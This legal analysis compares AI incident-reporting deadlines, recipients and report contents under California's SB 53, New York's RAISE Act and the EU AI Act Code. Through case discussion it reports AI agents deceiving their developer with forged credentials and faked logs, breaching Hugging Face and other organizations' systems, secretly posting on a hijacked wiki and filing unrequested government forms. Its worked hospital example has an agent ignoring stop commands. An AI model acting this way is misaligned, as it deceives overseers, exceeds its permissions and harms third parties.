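Based on the facts public by the end of August, a report was arguably mandatory and certainly prudent. Filing one would have taken OpenAI little effort, since Cal OES asks for few details. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so he may not have known about the forged credentials or the faked logs. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

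### The same breach under New York's law

New York's act would probably not have changed the result, because its four tests are the same as California's. The same doubts about deception would have arisen, but OpenAI would have had far less time to resolve them.

New York's law might have been harder to apply, because it covers only models with some connection to the state. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, would almost certainly qualify. The research model, which carried out most of the attack, would qualify only if OpenAI had developed or operated it in New York.

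The original 2025 bill would have been more likely to cover the breach, because its list of safety incidents still included critical failures of controls. The New York office could partly make up for the loss of that category through its own rules.

### Why the EU case for reporting was stronger

OpenAI has signed the Code, which expressly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require an injury. OpenAI itself described a "platform-level compromise", so this incident is hard to call minor. The case is weaker under the AI Act alone, which requires one of the harms in Article 3(49). Hugging Face lost some private data, but there is little public evidence of serious harm to property or of a large-scale violation of data protection rights.

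The bigger dispute is about the research model, which OpenAI never put on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, points out that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and connects the reporting duty with market access. That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

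The Commission could avoid this problem by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, a trade association for small technology companies, argued that OpenAI had to report the incident because Sol was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on the copies it tested, but the Code treats different versions as the same model. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. These actions are probably enough to require a report, because the Code requires only that the model's involvement led to the breach.

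OpenAI could still argue that only the damage Sol caused counts, and that this damage was not serious. If the research model had acted alone, the company would have had a reasonable case for not reporting. This may be why Bastians and Herbosch consider the July breach reportable but are less confident that future breaches would be. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have not settled the matter either.

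### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

Other developers disclosed incidents after OpenAI did. None of these developers clearly had to report to California, and the same would have been true under New York's law if it had been in force.

| Incident | Was an EU report required? | Was a state report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models hacked three companies during security tests. | Probably, if a model on the EU market took part and a breach was serious | Probably not |
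| Anthropic's model filed visa forms on a live government site. | Probably not | No, without an injury |
| Meta's agents entered other organizations' systems. | Only if a harm in Article 3(49) followed | Probably not |
| Anthropic's model attacked a real software project during a UK government test. | Probably not | No, without an injury |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. | Doubtful, but OpenAI filed a report | Probably not |

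Anthropic disclosed the three hacks on 30 July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to conduct a large review of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its position in the EU resembles OpenAI's. If only unreleased models took part, Küsters' objection applies fully. In California, Anthropic would have to report the hacks only if they had injured someone or the models had deceived Anthropic itself.

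The rules barely cover misbehavior that causes no measurable harm, such as the visa forms Anthropic disclosed in October. Filling in a public form is not a cyberattack, even if nobody asked the model to do it. A false application in a real person's name could infringe that person's rights, but the Commission's draft guidance focuses on large-scale interference. The deception test in the state laws covers only deception of the developer, so a model that misleads a government does not meet it. Anthropic's public disclosure therefore seems to have been voluntary.

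Meta's agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems, which run their live services. Because Meta has not signed the Code, it would have to report the intrusion to the EU's AI Office only if it caused a harm listed in the Act. A company that had signed the Code, which is voluntary, could have to report the same intrusion even without such a harm.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project. Unless the attack led to a serious breach or another listed harm, it was at most a near miss under the Code, and a near miss alone did not require Anthropic to report. The states' deception test does not apply either, because the model targeted an outside project, not Anthropic. The institute did not have to report under any of the three regimes because it did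 not develop the model.

The Commission has publicly confirmed a formal report in only one case, the German wiki. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on the dormant site for two months, making about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Act's "without undue delay" standard, if it applied.

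OpenAI did not do the same for another incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report. Informal contact would not satisfy a duty to report under Article 55, if OpenAI has one, because a report under that article must cover possible corrective measures as well as the incident itself. Thomas Regnier, another spokesperson, made a similar point about the wiki case, saying that incident reports "are not just a tick-box".

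### OpenAI's amendment and Wiener's second thoughts

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August 2026 to make the law stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the act to cover frontier models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

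OpenAI's proposal would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it is partly wrong about why SB 53 did not clearly cover it. The act's definition of catastrophic risk already includes risks from a model's development and internal use. The main obstacle was that three of the act's four tests for a critical safety incident require harm. The word "could" in the proposal is therefore important, because it would cover dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. But the proposal describes a duty to monitor, and a company can monitor its models carefully without telling the state what it finds. To guarantee a report, the legislature would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

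OpenAI chose wording that closely fits its most embarrassing incident but fits the others much less well. The wording protects only third parties, so it would not cover an agent that attacks only its developer's own network. It also would not cover the visa forms, and probably not the German wiki, unless the agents obtained confidential information.

Some observers suspect that OpenAI has a commercial motive for requesting more regulation. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), suggested that OpenAI could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its competitors. OpenAI's figures for its security work are vague, but it describes "great cost and delays". The suspicion has more force if the legislature extends the new duties to all developers. If the duties applied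 only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53 does, they would spare startups and fall on companies such as Google and Meta, which can afford them.

In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because it had several ways to trigger a report. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have given the state an independent account of what OpenAI knew in May. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

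Wiener can think SB 53 is a useful law and still regret the compromises that got it signed. But neither of his statements is evidence that SB 53 required a report in July, and his praise for SB 1047 suggests he doubts that it did.

### The investigations and California's lawsuit

Despite the view of Cal OES, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. He then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, about what CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as a series of incidents. A subpoena can cover the internal messages and decisions from May to July that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine.

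In November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), his central claim is that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the breach. This claim is about prevention, and the state can pursue it without showing that the breach was a critical safety incident. A judgment on this claim for either side would therefore not establish whether OpenAI should have reported the breach to Cal OES. But evidence presented in court may show whether the agents set out to deceive OpenAI, the fact most needed to apply the deception test.

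The Commission has moved more slowly. In early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could begin before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Fining either company over the July hacks would be difficult because the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August. The Commission could more easily punish a failure to report that continued after that date.

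## When each deadline starts and ends

The three regimes' reporting periods start at different points in an investigation. The Code's periods start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. On the better reading of the act, the period starts at whichever happens first.

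After a death, New York's report is usually due first, followed by the EU's and then California's. The order can change if the incident has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, because the Code then allows only two days. If people are still in danger, the 24-hour imminent-risk report is due before all the others.

| Regime | Type of incident | Period | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (the Code) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
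| EU (the Code) | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU (the Code) | Death of a person | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU (the Code) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
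| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the imminent risk |

### Awareness of the model's involvement

Under Measure 9.3, in the text published by the European Commission, each period starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". They don't need to have established that the model caused the harm. If a developer finds its model's commands in a hospital's logs, it knows the model was involved, even if engineers need another month to establish whether those commands killed anyone. The period starts with that finding, as long as the developer at least suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model contributed to the harm. Learning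 that a hospital's systems have failed does not start the period if nothing yet points to the model.

Providers of high-risk AI systems have similar periods under a different article of the AI Act, which the law firm Latham & Watkins gives as 15 days in general, ten if a death may be involved, and two for widespread infringements. Those periods start when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident itself. The Code's later trigger makes sense for a model developer, which may read about a death in the news long before it learns that the hospital was using its model.

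If a deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company could delay it by not looking. The Code reduces this risk because it also commits signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell customers and other third parties how to report them. A developer that left the logs unopened might not have missed the ten-day deadline, but it would struggle to show that it had kept these commitments.

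The wording is hard to apply when the harm comes late. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its agent has damaged a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies as a result on 14 March. Counting ten days from 1 March would put the deadline before the death. The sensible reading is that the "incident" is the death, so the ten days start only when the developer knows both that the patient has died and that its model was involved.

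The Code's periods are also maximums. Article 55 still requires a report "without undue delay", so a signatory that had everything it needed on the first day but waited until the tenth could breach the Act. Measure 9.3 allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define the phrase. A developer would be unwise to rely on this exception for an ordinary shortage of staff or information, especially since the Code lets it send an incomplete report and note what is missing.

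### Why a late determination does not help in New York

New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of section 1422, puts "or" between the two triggers. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute useless, so they may be reluctant to let the developer choose which trigger applies. A lawyer could argue for that choice, which would make a report on time if filed within 72 hours of the formal determination, however long the company has had the facts. The reasonable-belief trigger would then have almost no purpose, because a company rarely determines that an incident has occurred before it has facts to support that belief.

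The section's history also counts against the argument. In the June 2025 version, according to the legal news site Mondaq, the 72 hours started when the developer learned of an incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Governor Hochul's December deal, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, mentioned only a determination, but the legislature then restored the reasonable-belief trigger. It probably would not have done so if companies could ignore that trigger.

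The 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act start once the developer has enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a reasonable developer would conclude from the logs that one has, the deadline runs even while the company's executives remain unconvinced. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison written before the final text became law, gives the trigger as "forming a reasonable belief", which is less strict than the enacted wording.

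But the facts must support every part of the definition. For the control test, they must indicate that the developer lost control of a frontier model, that someone died or was injured, and that the loss of control caused the death or injury. A hospital's message that its network is down and a patient has died is probably not enough by itself, but logs showing that an agent ignored stop commands a few minutes before the death probably are. The act does not define "reasonable belief", but the phrase must mean something less than certainty, or the company could keep delaying the deadline by asking for more tests.

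The same approach would have applied to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face if New York's law had been in force. Only the deception test could plausibly have made the breach reportable, so learning of the breach alone would not have started the 72 hours. They would have started when OpenAI learned enough about the forged credentials or faked logs to believe that the breach met that test. OpenAI has not said when that was.

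The 72 hours also do not start until the developer has *learned* the facts. Evidence in a log that nobody has read is not enough, because the act does not treat a company as knowing whatever a careful search would have found. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts, but American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. A developer should therefore assume that the period can start before the news reaches its lawyers. This could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the message board that one of the company's teams had seen in May.

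### New York's experience with its cybersecurity rule

The Department of Financial Services, which houses the New York office, already enforces a 72-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents at banks and insurers. The 72-hour period has run from the company's determination that an event qualifies. *The Problem with the New York Cybersecurity Guidelines*, an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that a determination cannot mean the first detection of a problem, because someone still has to assess the first report and decide whether the event qualifies. The article suggests that if the department wanted notice within 72 hours of detection, it should have written that into the rule. The RAISE Act's reasonable-belief trigger falls between detection and determination. It allows time to assess an alert, but not to wait for a committee to approve a conclusion that the facts already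 support.

The department has not accepted a long investigation as an excuse for late notice. In 2023, hackers used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from the insurer Delta Dental. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the insurer's affiliate found the flaw on its servers on 1 June and confirmed on 6 July that the hackers had taken files. On 27 November it finished establishing the scale of the theft, about 60,000 files. The companies notified the department on 15 December, more than five months after confirming the theft.

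In April 2026, two Delta Dental companies agreed to pay a $2.25 million penalty for reporting an incident late and for other failings, including poor procedures for disposing of data. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Hunton, another law firm, distinguishes between June, when the insurer became aware of the incident, and July, when it determined that the hackers had taken consumer data. The notice was far too late counting from either date, so the case does not settle exactly when the 72 hours began. Still, an AI developer should not expect the New York office to wait until the developer has measured all the harm. The Attorney General, who seeks the fines under the RAISE Act, may take a different view.

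### What counts as discovery in California

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The reporting section, in the copy at Counsel Stack, does not define discovery. Neither does *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES web page where developers reach the state's reporting portal. The 15 days could start at any of at least three points: when the first alert arrives, when the developer knows the facts that make the event reportable, or when it formally determines that the event is a critical safety incident.

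The first alert usually doesn't start the deadline, because the developer has to discover *the critical safety incident*. An engineer who sees only that a server is down hasn't yet done so. An alert would start the deadline if it already contained the important facts, for example that an agent had ignored a shutdown command and injured someone.

The deadline probably starts before the developer makes a formal determination. The same section allows an amended report when a developer "discovers information" after filing, and there the word can only mean finding something out, since companies don't formally determine that they have discovered information. The section also uses "discovers" for the 24-hour report. If discovery required a formal determination, a company could delay an emergency warning by postponing that determination, which would defeat the warning's purpose. SB 53's rule of liberal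 construction also supports the earlier date.

California's period therefore most likely starts when the developer knows the relevant facts, even if it has not yet classified them as a reportable incident. New York's period can still start earlier, because it begins once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California has no such trigger, so a developer with strong but incomplete evidence can more easily argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. For example, it might know that an agent disobeyed commands and that a patient died, but still be waiting for doctors to establish whether the two were connected. New York's 72 hours could run out during that wait.

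Under the rules of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a company is treated as having discovered a data breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. California could have included a similar rule in SB 53 but did not. The omission somewhat favors a developer that was slow to find the facts, though not one that had them and declined to act.

### The 24-hour report

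Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the 24 hours start when a developer learns that an incident "poses" an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The verb is in the present tense, so the risk must still exist when the developer learns of the incident. If an agent has killed someone but engineers have since shut it down and nobody else is in danger, the incident no longer poses an imminent risk. The incident still poses one if the agent has access to equipment that keeps patients alive.

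This rule has an odd gap. Three of the four tests for a critical safety incident are met only once harm has occurred. Suppose an agent has taken over a hospital's ventilators and will probably kill someone within the hour. Under those three tests, there is no critical safety incident until someone is hurt, so the developer has no incident posing an imminent risk to report. Only the deception test could require a warning before then. The duty to warn is therefore weakest when a warning could do the most good, though no responsible developer would keep quiet for this reason.

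The imminent-risk report goes to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, so it probably does not replace the ordinary report to Cal OES or the New York office. The Future of Privacy Forum describes New York's 72-hour period as "shortened" to 24 hours in an emergency, and the act does make the 72-hour duty "subject to" the 24-hour one. But neither law releases a developer from the ordinary report once it has warned someone else, so the safe course is to make both reports.

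### Updates and final reports

Unlike California and New York, the EU requires further reports after the first one. A signatory of the Code must send the AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may report them together, but the deadlines for the earliest incident still apply.

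An incident counts as resolved when the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory decides when those measures are complete. If it declares an incident resolved early, it can stop sending updates but has only 60 days to produce a full account of the cause. If it leaves the incident open, it has more time to investigate but must keep reporting every four weeks.

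The Code also divides the content between the reports. The initial report has seven parts:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of its involvement
- the developer's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

The developer can leave the root cause analysis and any patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, for a later report, but the final report must cover everything.

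In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its initial report "may file an amended report", but neither state's reporting section requires one, even if the developer finds that its first account was wrong. The New York office could change this by rule. For now, both states ask for much less than the EU, and their reporting channels collect only a few basic details. An employee who knows the facts could write the report in an hour, so New York's 72-hour deadline is less harsh than it looks beside the Code's ten days.

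Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. A summary that mentions an incident may not count as a report of it.

### How weekends and holidays count

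The EU has general rules for counting time, which appear in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council* (1971). For periods in days, they work as follows:

- The day of the triggering event does not count.
- The period ends at the end of its last day.
- Weekends and public holidays count, but if the last day falls on one, the period continues to the end of the next working day.
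- Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

These rules can double the Code's shortest deadline. If a developer becomes aware on Friday 8 January 2027 that its model has irreversibly disrupted a power station, the two calendar days end on Sunday. The rule on last days moves the deadline to Monday, but the period would then include only one working day, so the developer would have until the end of Tuesday 12 January.

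It is uncertain whether a developer may use the extra time, because the regulation applies to acts of the Council or the Commission, and the Code is a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. The AI Office may well count days in the usual EU way, since a code that supports a regulation would ordinarily follow the same conventions. But a signatory that relies on this without asking the Office risks filing late to gain a day or two. It would do better to exclude the day of the trigger, which is the ordinary way to read "two days after", and ignore the extensions for weekends.

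New York's general rules do not fit the RAISE Act neatly either. Casemine's *N.Y. General Construction Law § 20* excludes the day of the event from periods that a statute gives in days, but the RAISE Act gives its periods in hours. A developer should count 72 hours from the minute it learned the facts. If it instead counted three days and excluded the day it learned the facts, it would assume it had until midnight on the last day, when the deadline might have passed at nine that morning.

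New York State Senate's *Public holiday, Saturday or Sunday in statutes; extension of time* moves a deadline to the next business day if a period "computed from a certain day" ends on a weekend or public holiday. If the period ends at a specified hour, the new deadline is the same hour on that business day. Under this rule, 72 hours that ran out at 14:00 on a Saturday would end at 14:00 on Monday. A developer that wants the extension could cite the mention of a specified hour, but the RAISE Act counts from the moment when the developer learns certain facts, which is not obviously "a certain day". The extension would also produce a strange result for imminent risks, because a company that discovered on Friday afternoon that people might die would have until Monday afternoon to warn anyone. A court might allow the extension for the ordinary report and refuse it for the emergency one, though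 the wording gives little basis for treating them differently.

SB 53's reporting section does not mention weekends. California's general rules on time, in sections 12 and 12a of its Code of Civil Procedure, exclude the first day and move a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next day that is neither. Under these rules, a developer that discovers an incident on a Friday or Saturday gets more than SB 53's 15 days to report it. If it discovered one on Friday 8 January 2027, for example, the report would be due on Monday 25 January instead of Saturday 23 January.

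### The hospital incident on a calendar

Suppose the death in the Lyon hospital happens in the first days of 2027, just after New York's law takes effect. The developer is based in San Francisco and has signed the Code. Its model is on the EU market, took more than 10^26 operations to train and was partly developed in New York. All times are in San Francisco time.

On Monday 4 January at 09:00, the developer receives an alert that the hospital's network has failed and a patient has died. The hospital runs an agent built on the developer's model, along with software from several other companies, and nobody yet knows what went wrong. On Tuesday 5 January at 14:00, engineers find logs showing that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop and changed the network's settings minutes before the patient's monitoring failed. The agent still has access to part of the network. On Thursday 7 January,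 the developer's incident committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The logs are the most important evidence for every regime. They make the developer aware of its model's involvement, they are sufficient for a reasonable belief, and on the best reading of SB 53 they are also the discovery. Counting from Tuesday gives these deadlines:

| Report | Due |
|---|---|
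| Imminent-risk report, both states | Wednesday 6 January, 14:00 |
| EU initial report, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | End of Thursday 7 January |
| New York report | Friday 8 January, 14:00 |
| EU initial report, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | End of Sunday 10 January, or of Monday 11 January with the EU's weekend rule |
| EU initial report, for the death | End of Friday 15 January |
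| California report | Wednesday 20 January |

The imminent-risk report is due first because other patients are still in danger. If engineers had cut off the agent's access before they read the logs, this report would not be required, and the earliest possible deadline would be Thursday.

Thursday's deadline applies only if the hospital cannot fully recover, for example because the agent destroyed patient records that nobody can reconstruct. The developer may not know by Thursday whether full recovery is possible, so it is prudent to file an initial report by then. One report can cover the disruption, any cybersecurity breach and the death, so the developer gains little by waiting for the later EU dates. The Code does not specify a time zone, and midnight at the end of Thursday in Brussels, where the Commission is based, is 15:00 on Thursday in San Francisco.

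The New York report is due on Friday at 14:00 because the logs were sufficient on Tuesday. The committee's decision on Thursday does not change that. If only a determination could start the 72 hours, they would end on Sunday 10 January, or perhaps on Monday under the state's weekend rule. If the committee had taken until the following week to decide, it would already have missed the deadline.

California's date moves with the meaning of discovery:

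| Reading of "discovery" | Date of discovery | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | Monday 4 January | Tuesday 19 January |
| Knowledge of the relevant facts | Tuesday 5 January | Wednesday 20 January |
| Formal determination | Thursday 7 January | Friday 22 January |

The difference in this example is only three days, and a developer that files by 19 January need not worry about it. But if the committee did not make its determination until Monday 1 February, the last reading would put the deadline on 16 February, nearly four weeks after the deadline based on the logs.

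A more informative alert would have made almost every deadline earlier. If Monday's message had shown that the agent was ignoring commands and had caused the death, the imminent-risk report would have been due on Tuesday at 09:00, five hours before the engineers found the logs. New York's deadline would have been Thursday at 09:00, possibly before the committee had met. The EU report on the death would have been due by the end of 14 January, and the California report on 19 January under either of the first two readings.

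The EU's later deadlines depend on when the developer files its initial report and when it resolves the incident. If it files on Thursday 7 January, its first update is due by Thursday 4 February. If it adopts its last corrective measure on Monday 1 March, the final report is due by Friday 30 April. By then the developer may understand the cause quite differently than it did in the first week. It must explain the change to the AI Office, but it does not have to update its January reports to California and New York.

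## Who receives the reports, and keeping them consistent

In the weeks after the death in Lyon, the developer may have to report it to the AI Office, a French authority, Cal OES, the New York office and an emergency service. Different employees may write these reports on different days, in answer to different questions. Some differences are unavoidable because the legal tests differ, but others could look like an attempt to mislead. In California and New York, some misleading statements are themselves violations.

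### The recipients

Article 55 requires developers to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but does not define when reporting to national authorities is appropriate. Recital 115 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115*) refers to "the Commission and national competent authorities" without that qualification. Since a recital cannot override an article, a developer need not send every report to 27 countries. The sensible choice is the country where the harm occurred, which in this case is France.

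The French authority may also hear from the company that built the hospital's agent. Providers of high-risk AI *systems* will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). If the agent counts as high-risk, French officials could receive separate accounts from its builder and the model's developer, each of whom has reason to blame the other.

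In California and New York, the ordinary report goes to one named office. The imminent-risk report goes to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which can be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. Neither law requires that authority to be in the state, or even in the United States. For the patients in Lyon, the appropriate authority is a French emergency or health service.

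### Whether the 24-hour disclosure replaces the ordinary report

Several legal summaries describe the 24-hour disclosure as an alternative to the ordinary state report. McGuireWoods (2025) writes that developers must report within 15 days "or within 24 hours" if the risk is imminent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the 15-day rule applies "unless" the risk is imminent. Both state laws give this reading some support by making the ordinary duty "subject to" the urgent one.

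The urgent disclosure is better read as adding to the ordinary report than replacing it. "Subject to" normally means that one rule prevails if two conflict, and these two duties don't. A developer can warn the French authorities on Wednesday and still report to Cal OES two weeks later. The disclosure informs someone who can protect people, and neither law specifies what it must contain. The ordinary report goes to an office that must review it and include the incident in annual statistics. If a call to the police replaced that report, Cal OES might have no record of the most dangerous incidents. An imminent risk can also emerge after the developer has filed the ordinary report, and a later disclosure cannot replace a report already filed.

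One report can sometimes satisfy both duties. Cal OES is a public safety agency, so if it is the right body to handle the emergency, a full report filed there within 24 hours should be enough for California. This is less likely to work in New York, where the office that receives reports is part of a financial regulator with no emergency responders.

### What each report must contain

California and New York require their reporting channels to collect the same four items, and the EU asks for much more. The Commission published a template for incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The table compares the states' items with those in Measure 9.2 of the Code, from the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*.

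| Subject | California and New York | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or the best estimates |
| Events | A "short and plain statement" | The harm, the people affected and the chain of events |
| Legal basis | Reasons the incident qualifies | No separate item |
| Model | Whether the incident was associated with internal use | Which model was involved, and the material that shows its involvement |
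| Corrective measures | No item | What the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities |
| Root cause | No item | The model's outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed |
| Patterns | No item | Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses |

For Lyon, the state reports could be a few sentences long. The EU's final report would have to explain which commands the agent issued, what input prompted them and why the safeguards did not stop it. A signatory has to provide only what it knows and may redact the report as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect the patient's personal data.

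Unlike the Code, the states require a developer to give the reasons why the incident qualifies, which means taking a legal position, perhaps before it knows the cause. It can make this easier by writing that the facts "may meet" the control test and explaining what is still uncertain. In the EU, it can describe the harm and the model's suspected involvement without arguing that any particular definition applies.

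The table does not include when the developer learned of the incident, although every deadline depends on it. An authority could therefore receive a complete report and be unable to tell whether it was late. The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), does have fields for the date of the incident, the time of its detection and the date when the company became aware that it was reportable. It also has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the template for systemic-risk models has no such field. A developer should therefore label each report as initial, follow-up or final and state when it learned the important facts.

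The states may soon require more reporting. In November 2026, state officials in California recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same month, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

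### Who else can read a report

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get one through a public-records request. The exemptions cover reports submitted to Cal OES or the New York office, but they do not clearly cover an imminent-risk report to a police force, whose confidentiality may depend on that force's own rules. The exemptions also do not make a report privileged in court. If the patient's family sued the developer, they could still ask a judge to order the developer to produce its copy.

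In the EU, the Code's recitals apply Article 78 of the AI Act to information sent to the AI Office. That article requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, though they may still exchange information and issue warnings.

Outsiders can struggle to find out whether a report exists. On 18 September 2026, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not its agents' takeover of the German wiki. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki. Both could be right if OpenAI filed that report later, but the public cannot check without seeing its date.

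New York's office can share reports much more widely than Cal OES can. California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send them only to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the New York office send them at its discretion to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include Cal OES, a federal agency and probably the European Commission. The office must also consider sending them to New York's Attorney General, who can seek fines.

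New York can therefore share a report with California more easily than California can share one with New York. Cal OES could send a report to New York only if "appropriate state agencies" included those of other states, which is not the natural reading. In the Lyon example, the New York report is due 12 days before the California one, so Cal OES officials may have read the New York report by the time they receive their own.

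New York's protections for shared reports are also weaker. California officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing on a report, whereas the New York office "may consider" them. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public-records law, but that exemption does not bind a federal agency or another state, whose own disclosure rules could then matter more than New York's.

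Each state must also publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to identify the company involved in an anonymized incident, especially if the press has covered it.

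### What counts as a conflicting disclosure

None of the three regimes defines a conflicting disclosure. A workable definition is that two disclosures about one incident conflict if they cannot both be accurate, even allowing for the different legal tests and what the developer knew on each date. They can conflict about the facts, the cause, the severity or the time of discovery. The table gives an example of each from Lyon, along with a legitimate difference.

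| Subject | Legitimate difference | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The New York report mentions one death. A later EU update mentions two, because doctors have since linked a second death to the failure. | On the same day, the developer tells the AI Office that the agent ignored stop commands and tells New York that nobody sent any. |
| Cause | The developer tells the AI Office that it suspects the agent contributed to the death. After two more weeks of investigation, it tells California that the agent caused it. | The developer blames the agent in one report and the hospital's software in another, with no new evidence. |
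| Severity | The death is a serious incident in the EU. The developer does not classify it as a critical safety incident in either state, because the agent malfunctioned but staff could still stop it. | The developer calls the death a critical safety incident in New York and denies in California that it is one, on the same facts. |
| Time of discovery | The developer gives Monday as the day it learned that its model was involved, and Tuesday as the day it learned that the agent was out of control. | The developer tells New York that it read the decisive logs on Tuesday and tells California that it read them on Thursday. |

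Differences in the reported facts are the hardest to excuse, because the number of commands the hospital's staff sent is the same under every legal test. A new fact can explain a difference, but only if the later report identifies it as new. A developer's account can also conflict with somebody else's. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw when they targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation, according to Euractiv. The two sides disagree about what the agents were trying to do, so choosing a different legal definition would not resolve the dispute.

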